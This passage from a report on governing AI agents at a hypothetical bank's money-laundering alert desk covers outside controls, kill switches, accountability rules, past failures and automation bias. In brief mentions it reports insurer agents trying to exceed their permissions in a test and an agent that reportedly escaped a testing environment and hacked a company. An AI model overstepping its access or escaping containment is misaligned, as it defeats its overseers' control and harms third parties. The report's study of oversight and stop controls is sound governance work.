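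In the first arrangement, the model received the policy as written instructions. In the second, the researchers added controls outside the model, most importantly fixed rules that decided clear cases. For example, the rules sent a case above $1 million with a risk score over 0.7 to a person and deferred one with very little information. Other controls rejected explanations that were too short or repetitive, listed the possible decisions, and hid a random number from the model until it had scored the options. The researchers then repeated the comparison with raised risk scores, with missing information, and with cases close to the rules' thresholds, for 2,400 results in all.

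| Measure | Written policy only | With outside controls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, normal cases | 42.2% | 90.9% |
| Deferrals without useful information, normal cases | 27.3% | 7.4% |
| Correct decisions, missing information | 33.1% | 38.8% |
| Deferrals without useful information, missing information | 45.3% | 8.8% |
| Correct decisions, cases near thresholds | 33.9% | 63.6% |

A deferral counted as lacking useful information unless it named details of the case and explained why they prevented a decision. "Further review is needed" does neither, and an analyst who received it would have to start again.

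The improvement came from taking decisions away from the model. The rules settled about a third of the normal cases, and their deferrals were guaranteed a perfect score because the researchers had written the templates. About 41% of the deferrals the model wrote itself under the second arrangement lacked useful information, which was no better than before. The researchers had also used scoring rules to produce the correct answers, which probably favoured an arrangement built on rules. The drop in empty deferrals was statistically significant only when information was missing, partly because the model deferred few cases under the written policy.

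So the headline numbers probably overstate what a bank would gain, and the test was narrow because it used one older model on invented cases. A smaller result may be more useful to a board. When the researchers reversed the order of the facts and softened the description of the risk, decisions changed in 33% of cases with written instructions and in 26% with the outside controls. A fixed rule gives the same answer however someone words the case, but only in the cases it covers.

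When information was missing and outside controls were in place, nearly all the deferrals were well explained, but most of the decisions were wrong. A bank that judged its agents by how well they documented their decisions could overlook these errors.

The study did not test whether agents would try to exceed their permissions. The life insurer's agents did try in the test that DIGIT describes, which is a reason to set limits that hold even when the model attempts a prohibited action. For example, an agent whose credentials do not allow it to delete files cannot delete them, even if it is manipulated into trying.

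Outside controls can fail too. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Express Tribune. A bank should therefore try to break the limits it sets on its agents before relying on them, and give each agent only the permissions it needs.

A rule can also fail because an agent gives it the wrong facts. If the records agent misreads a deposit of 10,500 as 1,050, a rule that sends deposits above 5,000 to a senior analyst will not apply. Engineers can avoid this by having the rule read the amount from the payment system. The bank still needs written instructions and human judgement for questions that no rule can decide, such as whether a café owner's explanation is believable.

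### Whether agents should close 4,000 alerts alone

Suppose the hypothetical bank's executives ask the board to let agents close the 4,000 lowest-risk alerts each month without an analyst, leaving the other 6,000 for analysts to decide. The executives estimate that 0.5% of the automatic closures would involve activity the bank should have reported. That would mean 20 missed reports a month (4,000 × 0.005), compared with the 200 reports the desk normally files.

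An accuracy of 99.5% makes the agents' selection look more impressive than it is, because very few alerts lead to a report in the first place. Across the desk, 200 in 10,000 do, or 2%. If the bank chose 4,000 alerts at random and closed them unread, it would be right about 98% of the time and would miss about 80 reports. The agents' selection avoids 60 of those 80 misses, which is still a real achievement.

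The board should also ask how many of those 20 reports the analysts would have missed anyway. If they would have missed five, the change means 15 fewer reports a month.

On the other side, it takes eight analysts to review 4,000 alerts a month. If each analyst costs the bank $100,000 a year, cutting those jobs would save $800,000 and miss 240 reports, or about $3,300 per missed report. Few directors would want to defend that trade to a supervisor. The saving may also be smaller, because low-risk alerts probably take less time than average.

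The proposal is more attractive if the bank keeps all 20 analysts. Each would then have 15 alerts a day instead of 25, and about 32 minutes per alert instead of 19. If the extra time helped them find more than 20 suspicious cases a month that they now miss, the desk would catch more money laundering overall. This is the best argument for the change, but the executives cannot use the same hours to cut costs and to improve investigations.

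A backlog makes the decision harder. Suppose alerts rise to 11,000 a month while the analysts can still decide only 10,000. After six months, 6,000 alerts are waiting, and at the usual rate about 120 of them should lead to a report. The board could compare four responses:

| Response | Backlog after six months | Reports missed each month through automatic closure | Yearly staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|
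| Change nothing | 6,000 | 0, but many reports are late | No change |
| Hire two analysts | 0 | 0 | $200,000 more |
| Agents close the 1,000 simplest alerts, with 0.1% wrong | 0 | 1 | No change |
| Agents close 4,000 alerts, with 0.5% wrong | 0 | 20 | No change, or $600,000 less if the bank cuts six analysts |

On these figures, the backlog is a poor reason to approve the 4,000 closures, because two more analysts or a much smaller change would deal with it. But hiring takes time, so the board might reasonably choose both and end the automatic closures when the new analysts are ready.

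The estimated error rate may also be unreliable. Criminals who work out which payments the agents close will send more of their money through similar payments, and a shared blind spot could concentrate the errors on one kind of customer. If the rate rose to 1%, the desk would miss 40 reports a month. At 2% it would miss 80, which is no better than choosing at random.

A board also cannot declare 20 missed reports acceptable, because banks generally have a legal duty to report activity they find suspicious, and a risk tolerance does not suspend that duty. The board would need legal advice on whether that duty allows the process to close any alerts without an analyst.

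If the advice allowed it, the board could refuse to let agents close the 4,000 alerts without an analyst's approval, and let them close only the 1,000 simplest for six months. It would first have to change its risk appetite, which prohibits agents from closing any alert without that approval. The board could exclude alerts involving cash, new foreign accounts or customers with linked accounts. It could also require every alert to go back to the analysts if the bank sampled closed alerts and estimated an error rate above 0.1%.

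### Who can stop the process, and how much of it

The Financial Stability Board uses "kill switch" for any mechanism that lets people halt or constrain an AI system, from a complete shutdown to a gradual return of the work to staff. Stephen T, who responded to the Board's consultation as an individual, argued that the final text should call for tested ways to deactivate material or high-risk agents, because agents' actions can be hard to reverse.

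Stopping the process should require less authority than restarting it. At the alert desk, any analyst could hold a single case, and a supervisor could withdraw one agent or one type of alert. The head of the desk and the head of compliance could each stop the whole process without the other's consent, since the head of the desk may be under pressure to keep it running. Restarting could require both to agree that staff have fixed the fault and tested the repair. Software could also pause the process automatically if, for instance, the share of alerts the agents recommend closing jumped from 90% to 97% in a day.

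A full shutdown is often unnecessary. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues suggest first monitoring the agent more closely, then reducing its authority, then isolating it in a test environment, and finally shutting it down in a controlled way. The right step at the desk would depend on the fault.

| Fault | First response | Work that can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The records agent misses linked accounts | Analysts search for linked accounts themselves before any closure | All four agents |
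| The checking agent passes incomplete files | Withdraw it, and have analysts check each file | The other three agents |
| An update to Model A changes the recommendations | Return to the earlier version, or stop all four agents if the supplier cannot provide it | Manual work only, if the agents stop |
| Someone manipulates an agent | Cut off its access and preserve the logs | Agents that did not receive its output |

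A partial shutdown is less effective because the agents share a model. The bank could withdraw the checking agent and still have three agents with the same fault.

The head of the desk can already stop the orchestrator from opening new cases, but agents working on a case could carry on. A complete stop also has to cancel their access to the bank's systems through a control that does not depend on the agents' cooperation.

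Staff then have to deal with the cases already in the process. DFSA's paper discusses completing unfinished work and reconciling outcomes as part of recovery. Suppose a faulty update arrives on Monday morning and somebody notices on Thursday evening. At 500 alerts a day, the desk has handled 2,000 alerts since the update and closed about 1,800. The bank needs to know which 1,800, so its records must show which version of each agent worked on each case.

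### Knight Capital's unread warnings

On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The software did not use AI, but the case is a well-documented example of a firm that could not stop its software in time despite having warnings and limits. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, described the events in an October 2013 order.

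Knight's engineers installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the stock market. They missed the eighth, which still held an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched the old function on. When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders to the market and continued even after the customers' orders had been filled. In response to 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

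The first warnings had arrived about an hour and a half earlier. Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but it had not connected the limit to any software that could block further orders. It relied on people watching a screen, and the system that fed the screen lagged when trading was heavy.

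Knight's staff tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old function there too and increased the losses. Knight had no written procedure for responding to such an incident. It later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

An anti-money-laundering desk would fail more slowly and less visibly than Knight did, but the hypothetical bank could easily make the same mistakes. Its checking agent might log "source unavailable" on hundreds of cases while no one is assigned to read the log. To avoid this, the bank could give each important warning a named recipient, a deadline for responding, and an action that follows automatically if the recipient misses it. The bank should also test rolling back to an earlier version, because Knight's attempt to do so spread the fault.

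### Working by hand and rehearsing the stop

The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests that firms relying on outside AI for important work should plan for losing it, either by switching to another supplier or by continuing the service manually. The hypothetical bank's agents all depend on Model A, so if it became unavailable, analysts would have to do the agents' work until engineers had connected and tested a different model.

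Suppose an analyst needs an hour to investigate an alert by hand. Twenty analysts could then handle about 160 of the 500 alerts that arrive each day, so 1,700 would be waiting after a five-day outage. Restarting the agents would not clear this backlog, because the desk normally has just enough analysts to keep up with new alerts. If overtime allowed 50 extra decisions a day, the desk would need 34 working days to catch up.

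These figures also affect the decision about the 4,000 alerts. If the bank had handed those closures to agents and cut eight analysts, the remaining 12 could decide only 96 alerts a day by hand, and the same outage would leave 2,020 waiting. The bank would have saved $800,000 a year, but it would have had a weaker fallback and more missed reports.

Since the analysts could not keep up, the bank should decide in advance which alerts they will handle first, perhaps those where money is about to leave the country. It might also arrange to borrow trained staff from other departments. The analysts also need to remember how to investigate without the agents. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues recommend measuring people's skills before automation begins and giving them regular practice on realistic cases, because someone who has only approved drafts for years may no longer be able to write one.

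A rehearsal would show whether the plan works. One morning, the bank could tell the desk that Model A has started recommending that almost every alert be closed, and ask the staff to respond as if this were true. An observer would time how long they take to stop the agents, check that no agent can still reach the bank's systems, and ask for a list of every alert closed since the supposed fault began. The analysts would then work by hand for the rest of the day, with extra staff so that real alerts were not delayed. The Financial Stability Board's draft also suggests exploring joint exercises with suppliers. These could show whether Supplier 1 can restore an earlier version of the model, and how long that takes.

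The first rehearsal will probably go badly. If staff need three days to find the affected closures, or each manual investigation takes two hours instead of one, the bank should reduce what the agents may do until it can recover faster.

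## Naming who answers for the process

When a rehearsal goes badly, someone has to fix the process, and a bank may find that this is nobody's job. In the building firm's case, the hypothetical desk missed the second account even though the technology team had built the records agent to its specification, both suppliers had delivered software that worked as described, and the analyst had read a file that looked complete. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the stages together could find a second account.

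### How responsibility gets lost

A responsibility gap is an outcome for which no individual is answerable. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn. He argued that neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict what such a machine will do, so blaming either seems unfair. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues apply the idea to groups of agents, where a violation can be attributable to the group as a whole but not to any of its members or their owners. Warning signs include a missing audit trail or an outcome for which no responsible person is named.

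In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao treat a participant as responsible for an outcome if that participant could have prevented it. They prove that if everyone can see all earlier decisions, a process has no responsibility gap only when it always gives some participant, at some point, the power to settle the result alone.

The analyst on the alert desk cannot see the search that missed the second account, and so cannot tell which closure to refuse. The desk therefore only appears to pass this test, even though the analyst can refuse any closure. Making the last person in the chain responsible for everything assigns responsibility formally without giving that person the information needed to exercise it.

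De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues add that checking a large process for every possible gap is computationally intractable. They recommend assigning people to answer for each part of the work and for the combined results.

### One owner for the outcome

The bank needs one executive who answers for whether the desk reports the right customers. That person must be able to change the agents, hire analysts and renegotiate supplier contracts, because a fix might require any of these. The head of the desk would be a poor choice because they could do none of these without asking someone else. A committee would be worse because each member could blame the others. The hypothetical bank chooses its chief operating officer.

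Handoffs need owners too. The manager of the stage that receives the work is often the best choice, because that manager knows what the stage needs and will notice if it is missing. Shared components need an owner who knows every process that uses them. If Supplier 1 changes Model A, one person should be responsible for telling the alert desk, the lending department and the complaints team.

| What someone must answer for | Who answers | What that person should be able to show |
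|---|---|---|
| The desk's authority limits and risk appetite | The board | That it understood the design's main weakness when it approved them |
| Whether the desk reports the right customers | Chief operating officer | Tests of final decisions, and what changed as a result |
| Daily running of the desk | Head of the desk | Staffing, waiting times and any stoppages |
| The records that reach the analysis agent | Head of investigations | That the search covers linked accounts |
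| The findings that reach the analyst | Deputy head of the desk | That old alerts and awkward facts survive into the case file |
| Model A and both supplier contracts | Chief technology officer | Every process that uses the model, and every change to it |
| The judgement on each case | The analyst | The reasons for the decision |
| Independent challenge | Head of compliance | Written objections, and how the bank dealt with them |
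| Independent audit | Head of internal audit | Tests of the desk, and of whether this table is true |

A real table would list each person's name, their deputy and the date they took over. The head of compliance should not design the agents, because compliance would then be challenging its own work. Internal audit should be even less involved. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues specify that auditors must not own changes to the agents' policies.

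Their own scheme does not always name a single owner. It uses RACI, a common management method that records who is responsible for doing a task, who is accountable for it, who gives advice and who receives information. For some controls it lists two accountable parties, such as "business and risk control" for stopping agents that drift. Letting both parties stop the agents is a sensible safeguard, but making both answer for a failure to stop them reopens the gap in accountability.

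When a process has a single owner, the other managers may stop worrying about the result. The bank can reduce that risk by keeping their narrower duties in the table and judging them on those duties. The chief operating officer would answer for missing the building firm's account, and the head of investigations would still have to explain why the search was too narrow.

### The British senior managers regime

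British law gives this kind of table legal force. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. It followed a parliamentary commission's 2013 finding that top bankers had dodged accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions.

Under the regime, the most senior people need a regulator's approval before they start work. Firms must certify every year that other staff whose jobs could cause significant harm are fit to do them. Conduct rules apply to almost everyone except support staff such as caterers and security guards.

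Each senior manager has a **statement of responsibilities**, which records the parts of the business that person manages. A bank also keeps a map of how these statements fit together, which helps regulators look for gaps and overlaps. If the hypothetical bank were British, its chief operating officer's statement might include "investigation of money-laundering alerts, including the work of AI agents and outside suppliers".

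British banks must also have a money laundering reporting officer, who needs regulatory approval and receives employees' reports of suspected money laundering. The bank could not hand that officer's legal duties to the chief operating officer. Its table would need another row, and the two statements would have to make clear which duties belong to each officer.

The **duty of responsibility** allows a regulator to act against a senior manager personally if three things are true:

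1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which the breach occurred.
3. The manager did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of a person in that position to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

The regulator has to prove all three. An earlier plan would have presumed the manager guilty unless they could show they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament dropped it in 2016. The regulator can also use the conduct rules for senior managers, which require them to take reasonable steps to control the business effectively, make sure it follows the rules, and delegate work to suitable people and oversee them.

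Regulators have no fixed list for deciding whether a manager took **reasonable steps**. They consider what the manager knew or should have known, whether the manager asked for enough information, how well the manager supervised the people they delegated to, and how quickly the manager dealt with problems. Regulators are supposed to judge the manager by the circumstances at the time, not with hindsight.

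Suppose a regulator finds that the hypothetical desk missed dozens of linked accounts. The chief operating officer would have a weak defence if they had approved the desk because each agent passed its own test, without asking what the agents might miss together. Their defence would be much stronger if they had commissioned a test of closed alerts, found the weakness, set a date for repairing it and had analysts search by hand until then, even if the desk still missed some accounts. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that a number of firms are revisiting their frameworks for reasonable steps, mainly because the regime is now several years old.

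### What Parliament asked for and what regulators have published

Senior managers still have to work out how much they must understand about the AI systems they oversee. In the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, MPs urged the FCA to issue guidance on this by the end of the year, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). They also criticised regulators for a "wait and see" approach and called for stress tests of how firms would cope with market shocks caused by AI.

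A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI* describes the request a little differently, as guidance on accountability and the level of assurance expected from senior managers. The difference matters at the alert desk, where an executive with a shaky grasp of language models but excellent assurance from an independent test of 500 closed alerts would be in a better position to show reasonable steps than one who could explain the models fluently but had no evidence that the desk's decisions were right.

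In their responses that spring, regulators relied mostly on what they had already published. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) records the FCA's view that its 2024 AI Update had explained how the senior managers regime applies to AI.

The FCA also launched the Mills Review, a study of how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond, and published its final report on 6 July (Freshfields, *From assistant to decision-maker*, 2026). The review found the existing framework sound. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the senior managers regime will stay as it is, though the firm expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

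According to a summary by Aveni, an AI vendor, the review argues that the regime works well when people operate AI or collaborate with it, but less well when they only approve or observe its work, because firms then struggle to show that a person has meaningful control. The analysts at the alert desk are approvers, so the desk already faces this difficulty even though a person makes every decision. The review recommended clearer guidance on reasonable steps as firms delegate more to AI.

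A more drastic option would be to require every firm to make one senior manager responsible for AI. The FCA has consulted on this, and on adding AI to existing managers' statements or simply issuing guidance, according to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*. A separate AI role would ensure that someone is named, but probably the wrong person for the alert desk. The bank's head of AI could be responsible for every agent while nobody was responsible for missed money laundering. Adding the agents to the statement of the manager who already runs the work would make the same person responsible for both the agents and the outcome.

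The FCA then published its examples of good and poor practice on 19 October, and governance and accountability was one of the three main subjects, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). The FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, according to Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026). Lawyers told Law360 that they expected tougher supervision and enforcement after the regulator detected failings at more than 200 companies (*FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*).

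It is doubtful that the publication answered the MPs. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that it shed little light on what regulators expect. Six days later, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that accountability stays with the regulated firm and its senior management, even when another company supplies the technology. So the chief operating officer could not shift accountability to Supplier 1 if Model A failed. It is less clear how much checking of Supplier 1 would count as reasonable, and past enforcement is probably a better guide to that.

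### TSB's former chief information officer

In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform. The data transferred successfully, but the platform immediately began to fail, disrupting branch, telephone, online and mobile banking. TSB did not return to normal until December. It had outsourced much of the work to SABIS, a technology company owned by its Spanish parent, and SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors.

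The two British regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022. The following April, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he agreed to settle. The regulator found that Abarca had broken the conduct rule requiring senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business compliant.

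The failures it described were in checking a supplier, SABIS. Abarca did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the work, even when the bank had to replan the project. Shortly before the move, SABIS confirmed in writing that it was ready, but parts of that confirmation were expectations about work not yet done. Abarca did not do enough to challenge the confirmation.

The TSB case involved no AI, but the alert desk depends on suppliers in a similar way. A statement from Supplier 2 that its checking agent "is expected to detect incomplete files" would be a forecast, whereas a count of the incomplete files the agent had caught among the bank's own cases would be evidence. A new version of Model A would be a reason to reassess both suppliers, as the new plan was at TSB. The chief operating officer would also have to know about the company that provides Supplier 2's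 model, just as TSB needed to know about SABIS's subcontractors.

Abarca's case also has limits as a guide. He settled, so no tribunal tested the regulator's view of what was reasonable. The fine came five years after the failure, and banks now replace AI models faster than that.

### Directors' oversight duties in the United States

American company law is much more lenient. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have dealt with a failure very similar to the alert desk's. AmSouth, an Alabama bank, paid $50 million in fines and penalties in 2004 after its staff failed to report suspicious activity linked to an investment fraud. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf.

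In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a case against AmSouth's directors. Directors are liable for poor oversight only if they utterly failed to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. In both situations they must have known that they were neglecting their duty. AmSouth's directors had compliance staff, training and regular reports, and although the system had failed, they had not acted in bad faith.

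| | British senior manager | Delaware director |
|---|---|---|
| Who usually brings the case | A regulator | Shareholders, on the company's behalf |
| What the person must do | Take the steps one could reasonably expect in that job | Make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system and monitor it |
| Example | Abarca did not challenge a supplier enough, and paid a fine | AmSouth's directors had a system that failed, and won |
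| If the person saw only the alert desk's monthly totals | Probably exposed, for not asking whether the decisions were right | Probably safe, unless they ignored clear warnings |

Delaware's courts have since become somewhat stricter. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people. The court let the shareholders' claim proceed because they alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, the most important risk in the business. Money laundering could well be as important a risk for a bank. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a lower Delaware court held that executives also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas.

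A director who meets the Delaware standard therefore avoids one kind of lawsuit but may still have overseen the desk badly. Bank regulators can also act against individuals under other laws. One American penalty shows where an executive's responsibility for an alert desk begins.

### What the analyst answers for and what the executive answers for

In March 2020 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury, fined Michael LaFontaine $450,000. LaFontaine had been chief operational risk officer at U.S. Bank, which capped the number of alerts its monitoring software could generate, so investigators never received alerts beyond the cap. The bank also employed too few people to review even the reduced number, and staff had warned LaFontaine that the caps were dangerous.

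The same reasoning gives a fair way to divide responsibility at the hypothetical desk. Analysts answer for their judgement on what they were shown, and the executive answers for the analysts' working conditions, including their workload, the time for each case, the information in the file and the incentives.

| What happened | What the analyst answers for | What the executive answers for |
|---|---|---|
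| The file mentions a new foreign account, and the analyst overlooks it | Missing it, if there was time to read the file properly | The lack of time, if there was not |
| The file omits a second account that no agent retrieved | Nothing, unless the file contained a clue | The narrow search |
| The analyst notices that files often omit linked accounts and tells nobody | Keeping quiet | Giving staff a safe way to report problems |
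| The bank pays bonuses for closing alerts quickly, and the analyst approves a weak file | Approving a file they knew was weak | The bonus |

An executive can easily blur this division by giving analysts a new instruction. Suppose the bank learns about the linked accounts and tells analysts to search for them by hand, which takes four minutes per alert. At 25 alerts a day, the searches take 100 minutes of each analyst's eight hours. To read the files as carefully as before, analysts would need about 23 minutes per alert instead of 19, and the desk would need 24 analysts instead of 20.

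The four extra analysts would cost $400,000 a year. The chief operating officer could pay for them, have engineers widen the records agent's search, or ask the board to reduce the desk's work. If the officer issues the instruction without doing any of these, the analysts will skip some searches or read the files faster. Because of the written instruction, the next missed account will then look like an analyst's mistake.

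British law divides responsibility similarly. The conduct rules require an analyst to act with due skill, care and diligence, and a senior manager to control the business effectively. Under money-laundering law, a bank employee who has reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering and does not report it can go to prison for up to five years. But an employee who did not suspect anything has a defence if the employer failed to provide the required training. A bank therefore cannot promise its analysts that they will never be personally liable, which makes the quality of the files it gives them more important.

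### The moral crumple zone

Even when responsibility is divided fairly on paper, blame may not follow that division after a scandal. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, who often had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

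One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it only showed that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. Many accounts blamed human error, though the control room's design and the operators' training had also contributed.

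The line "linked accounts: none found" in the building firm's file has the same defect as that light. It records only that a search returned nothing, but the analyst reads it as a fact about the customer. If newspapers reported the case, the bank could truthfully say that a trained employee had reviewed and approved the closure.

The best argument against Elish is that reviewers sometimes fail, and a bank that never held them to account would be paying them only to sign. Analysts can refuse a closure or ask for more information, unlike a person who can only watch. Accountability may also improve their work. In a laboratory study published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people who had to answer for their accuracy followed faulty automated advice less often.

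A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 supports both sides. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. American accident investigators attributed the crash to the driver's distraction but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision of drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver deserved some of the blame, and Elish's theory explains why only the driver faced a criminal charge.

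Elish's argument is therefore stronger as a warning about how organisations distribute blame than as a reason to excuse every reviewer. The warning also applies to executives. If the chief operating officer had no power over the supplier contracts, naming them as owner would only put a more senior person in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where they take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

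Accident investigators use a substitution test to separate a person's mistake from a fault in the system. They ask whether other competent people would probably have done the same in that situation. The bank could include the building firm's file in the normal work of five other analysts, without telling them, and allow the usual 19 minutes. If four of the five also closed the alert, the fault would probably be in the process, and disciplining the first analyst would not fix it. If all five sent it back, the first analyst's own mistake would be a more likely explanation. Internal audit should run the test because the executive who owns the process has an interest in the result.

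## Making the analyst's review a real check

If four out of five analysts would have closed the building firm's alert, the hypothetical bank's approval step is a weak check. The Financial Stability Board's June draft calls human oversight meaningful when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and contrasts this with box-ticking. The two can look the same from outside, because an analyst who reads 25 files a day and one who clicks through them without reading both produce 25 decisions.

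### Six forms of human oversight

Under Practice 10, firms should match human oversight to the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI. The June draft describes six common forms of oversight.

| Form | What people do | Where it fits | At the hypothetical bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | Accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim | Analysts approve every closure and report |
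| Human on the loop | Check periodically, or step in when needed | Routine work with recognisable exceptions, such as a chatbot that alerts staff to a frustrated customer | Analysts would see only the files that the agents mark as uncertain |
| AI in the loop | Respond to alerts from AI that monitors other AI | The firm has too many uses of AI for people to watch | A monitor would warn the head of the desk that the recommendations had shifted |
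| Human in command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has, and manage its overall effect | Highly autonomous AI, such as agents | The board and the chief operating officer set the authority limits |
| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the AI | AI that can do damage quickly, such as trading algorithms | Staff can stop one agent or the whole desk |
| Contestability | Hear appeals and correct mistakes | Decisions that customers know about, such as loan refusals | Customers can rarely challenge a report |

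A firm can combine these forms. Approving every decision suits the alert desk because the bank cannot easily undo a wrong closure or report, and a delay of a few hours rarely matters. It would not suit card payments, which a bank must accept or refuse while the customer waits.

Contestability helps the desk least because many countries forbid a bank to tell customers that it has reported them. A customer can appeal against a loan refusal, but an innocent café owner who has been reported has no chance to explain the festival stall. The analyst's review therefore has to catch more of the mistakes that an appeal might otherwise correct.

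Individual reviewers also have a narrow view. If a fault affected 1% of files, an analyst who reviews 500 files a month would see about five faulty ones and might not connect them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) therefore separates three kinds of overseer, using recruitment as its example. A hiring manager judges whether the AI's assessment of each applicant is fit to use, a technician monitors the system's overall performance, and compliance officers check for possible unfairness. Each needs different training. At the bank, someone other than the analysts would have to look for patterns across all 10,000 files. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests choosing staff who did not help design the system.

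### What the analyst needs

An analyst can check the agents' work only against something the agents did not produce. The building firm's file was complete and consistent, and no amount of careful reading would have revealed the director's other account. An ordinary program could have revealed it by listing every account that shares a director, address or telephone number with the customer and showing the list beside the file.

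Confidence scores are a weaker substitute. The draft suggests them as one way to prompt human attention, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing reviewers the system's confidence, the factors behind its answer and its known limits. But an account the agent never retrieved would not lower its confidence score, so the building firm's file could have carried a high one. A statement of limits would have served the analyst better. Unlike "linked accounts: none found", the note "searched one customer number only" would have given the analyst a reason to ask about accounts under other numbers.

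The analyst also needs enough time and competence to recognise a bad file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training that includes cases where the AI's answer is known to be wrong. An analyst who has only seen good files may not recognise a bad one, especially if it is just as well written.

Besides a way to reject files, analysts need to know that they have the authority to overrule the agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that doing so should not damage their careers when they have throughput targets. Suppose a bank expects 25 decisions a day, and explaining why a file should go back takes ten extra minutes. An analyst who sends back four files loses 40 minutes and misses the target, so a colleague who approves all 25 gets a better appraisal.

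The bank can easily change this incentive by asking analysts for a short written reason whether they agree or disagree, so that agreeing is no longer quicker. It can also judge analysts on a sample of their decisions. The Financial Stability Board's draft similarly proposes performance measures that reward the quality of oversight. Rewarding disagreement itself would be a mistake, because analysts could then earn a bonus by sending back good files.

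Finally, firms have to act on analysts' rejections. The draft calls for firms to track when people override AI, look for patterns and use them to improve the system and the oversight. If analysts return dozens of files a month because accounts are missing, and the records agent repeats the same search each time, the analysts will reasonably conclude that returning files is pointless.

### How people review AI output

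Automation bias can lead reviewers to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem that the machine did not flag (an error of omission). In the building firm's case, the analyst made both errors, accepting a bad recommendation and never looking for what was missing.

Much of the early research into over-reliance on automation concerned aviation and other automated monitoring. Later work found the same problem in professional judgement. In a 2020 experiment, dermatologists became less accurate when researchers showed them an AI's wrong answer. But Stevenson found in 2018 that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a new risk-scoring tool and then gradually returned to their earlier practice. A bank's reviewers can therefore ignore good advice as well as follow bad advice.

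*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), one of the more recent experiments, closely resembles a case review by experts. Pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. The researchers checked whether each answer fell above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI, the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct answer in 38, about 7% of the 560.

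Time pressure did not change that 7%, but it made the experts' estimates less accurate when they followed bad advice. After filtering, too little data remained for a formal statistical test, so this only hints at what a rushed desk might do. The 7% also understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right or agreed with the expert. The experts had already formed their own views, which the bank's analysts do not do before reading a case file.

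The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they viewed AI favourably. The annotation task was simpler than judging a customer's payments, but the extra work resembles the explanation an analyst has to write when returning a file.

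Some groups resist wrong AI advice better than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task, after five practice rounds with feedback. When the AI gave wrong advice on an easy question, West Point participants had about 60% lower odds of following it, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. Neither experience with AI nor attitudes to it had a clear effect, though the result for attitudes conflicts with the larger experiment. The comparison cannot show whether military training made the difference or the academy selects people who are harder to sway.

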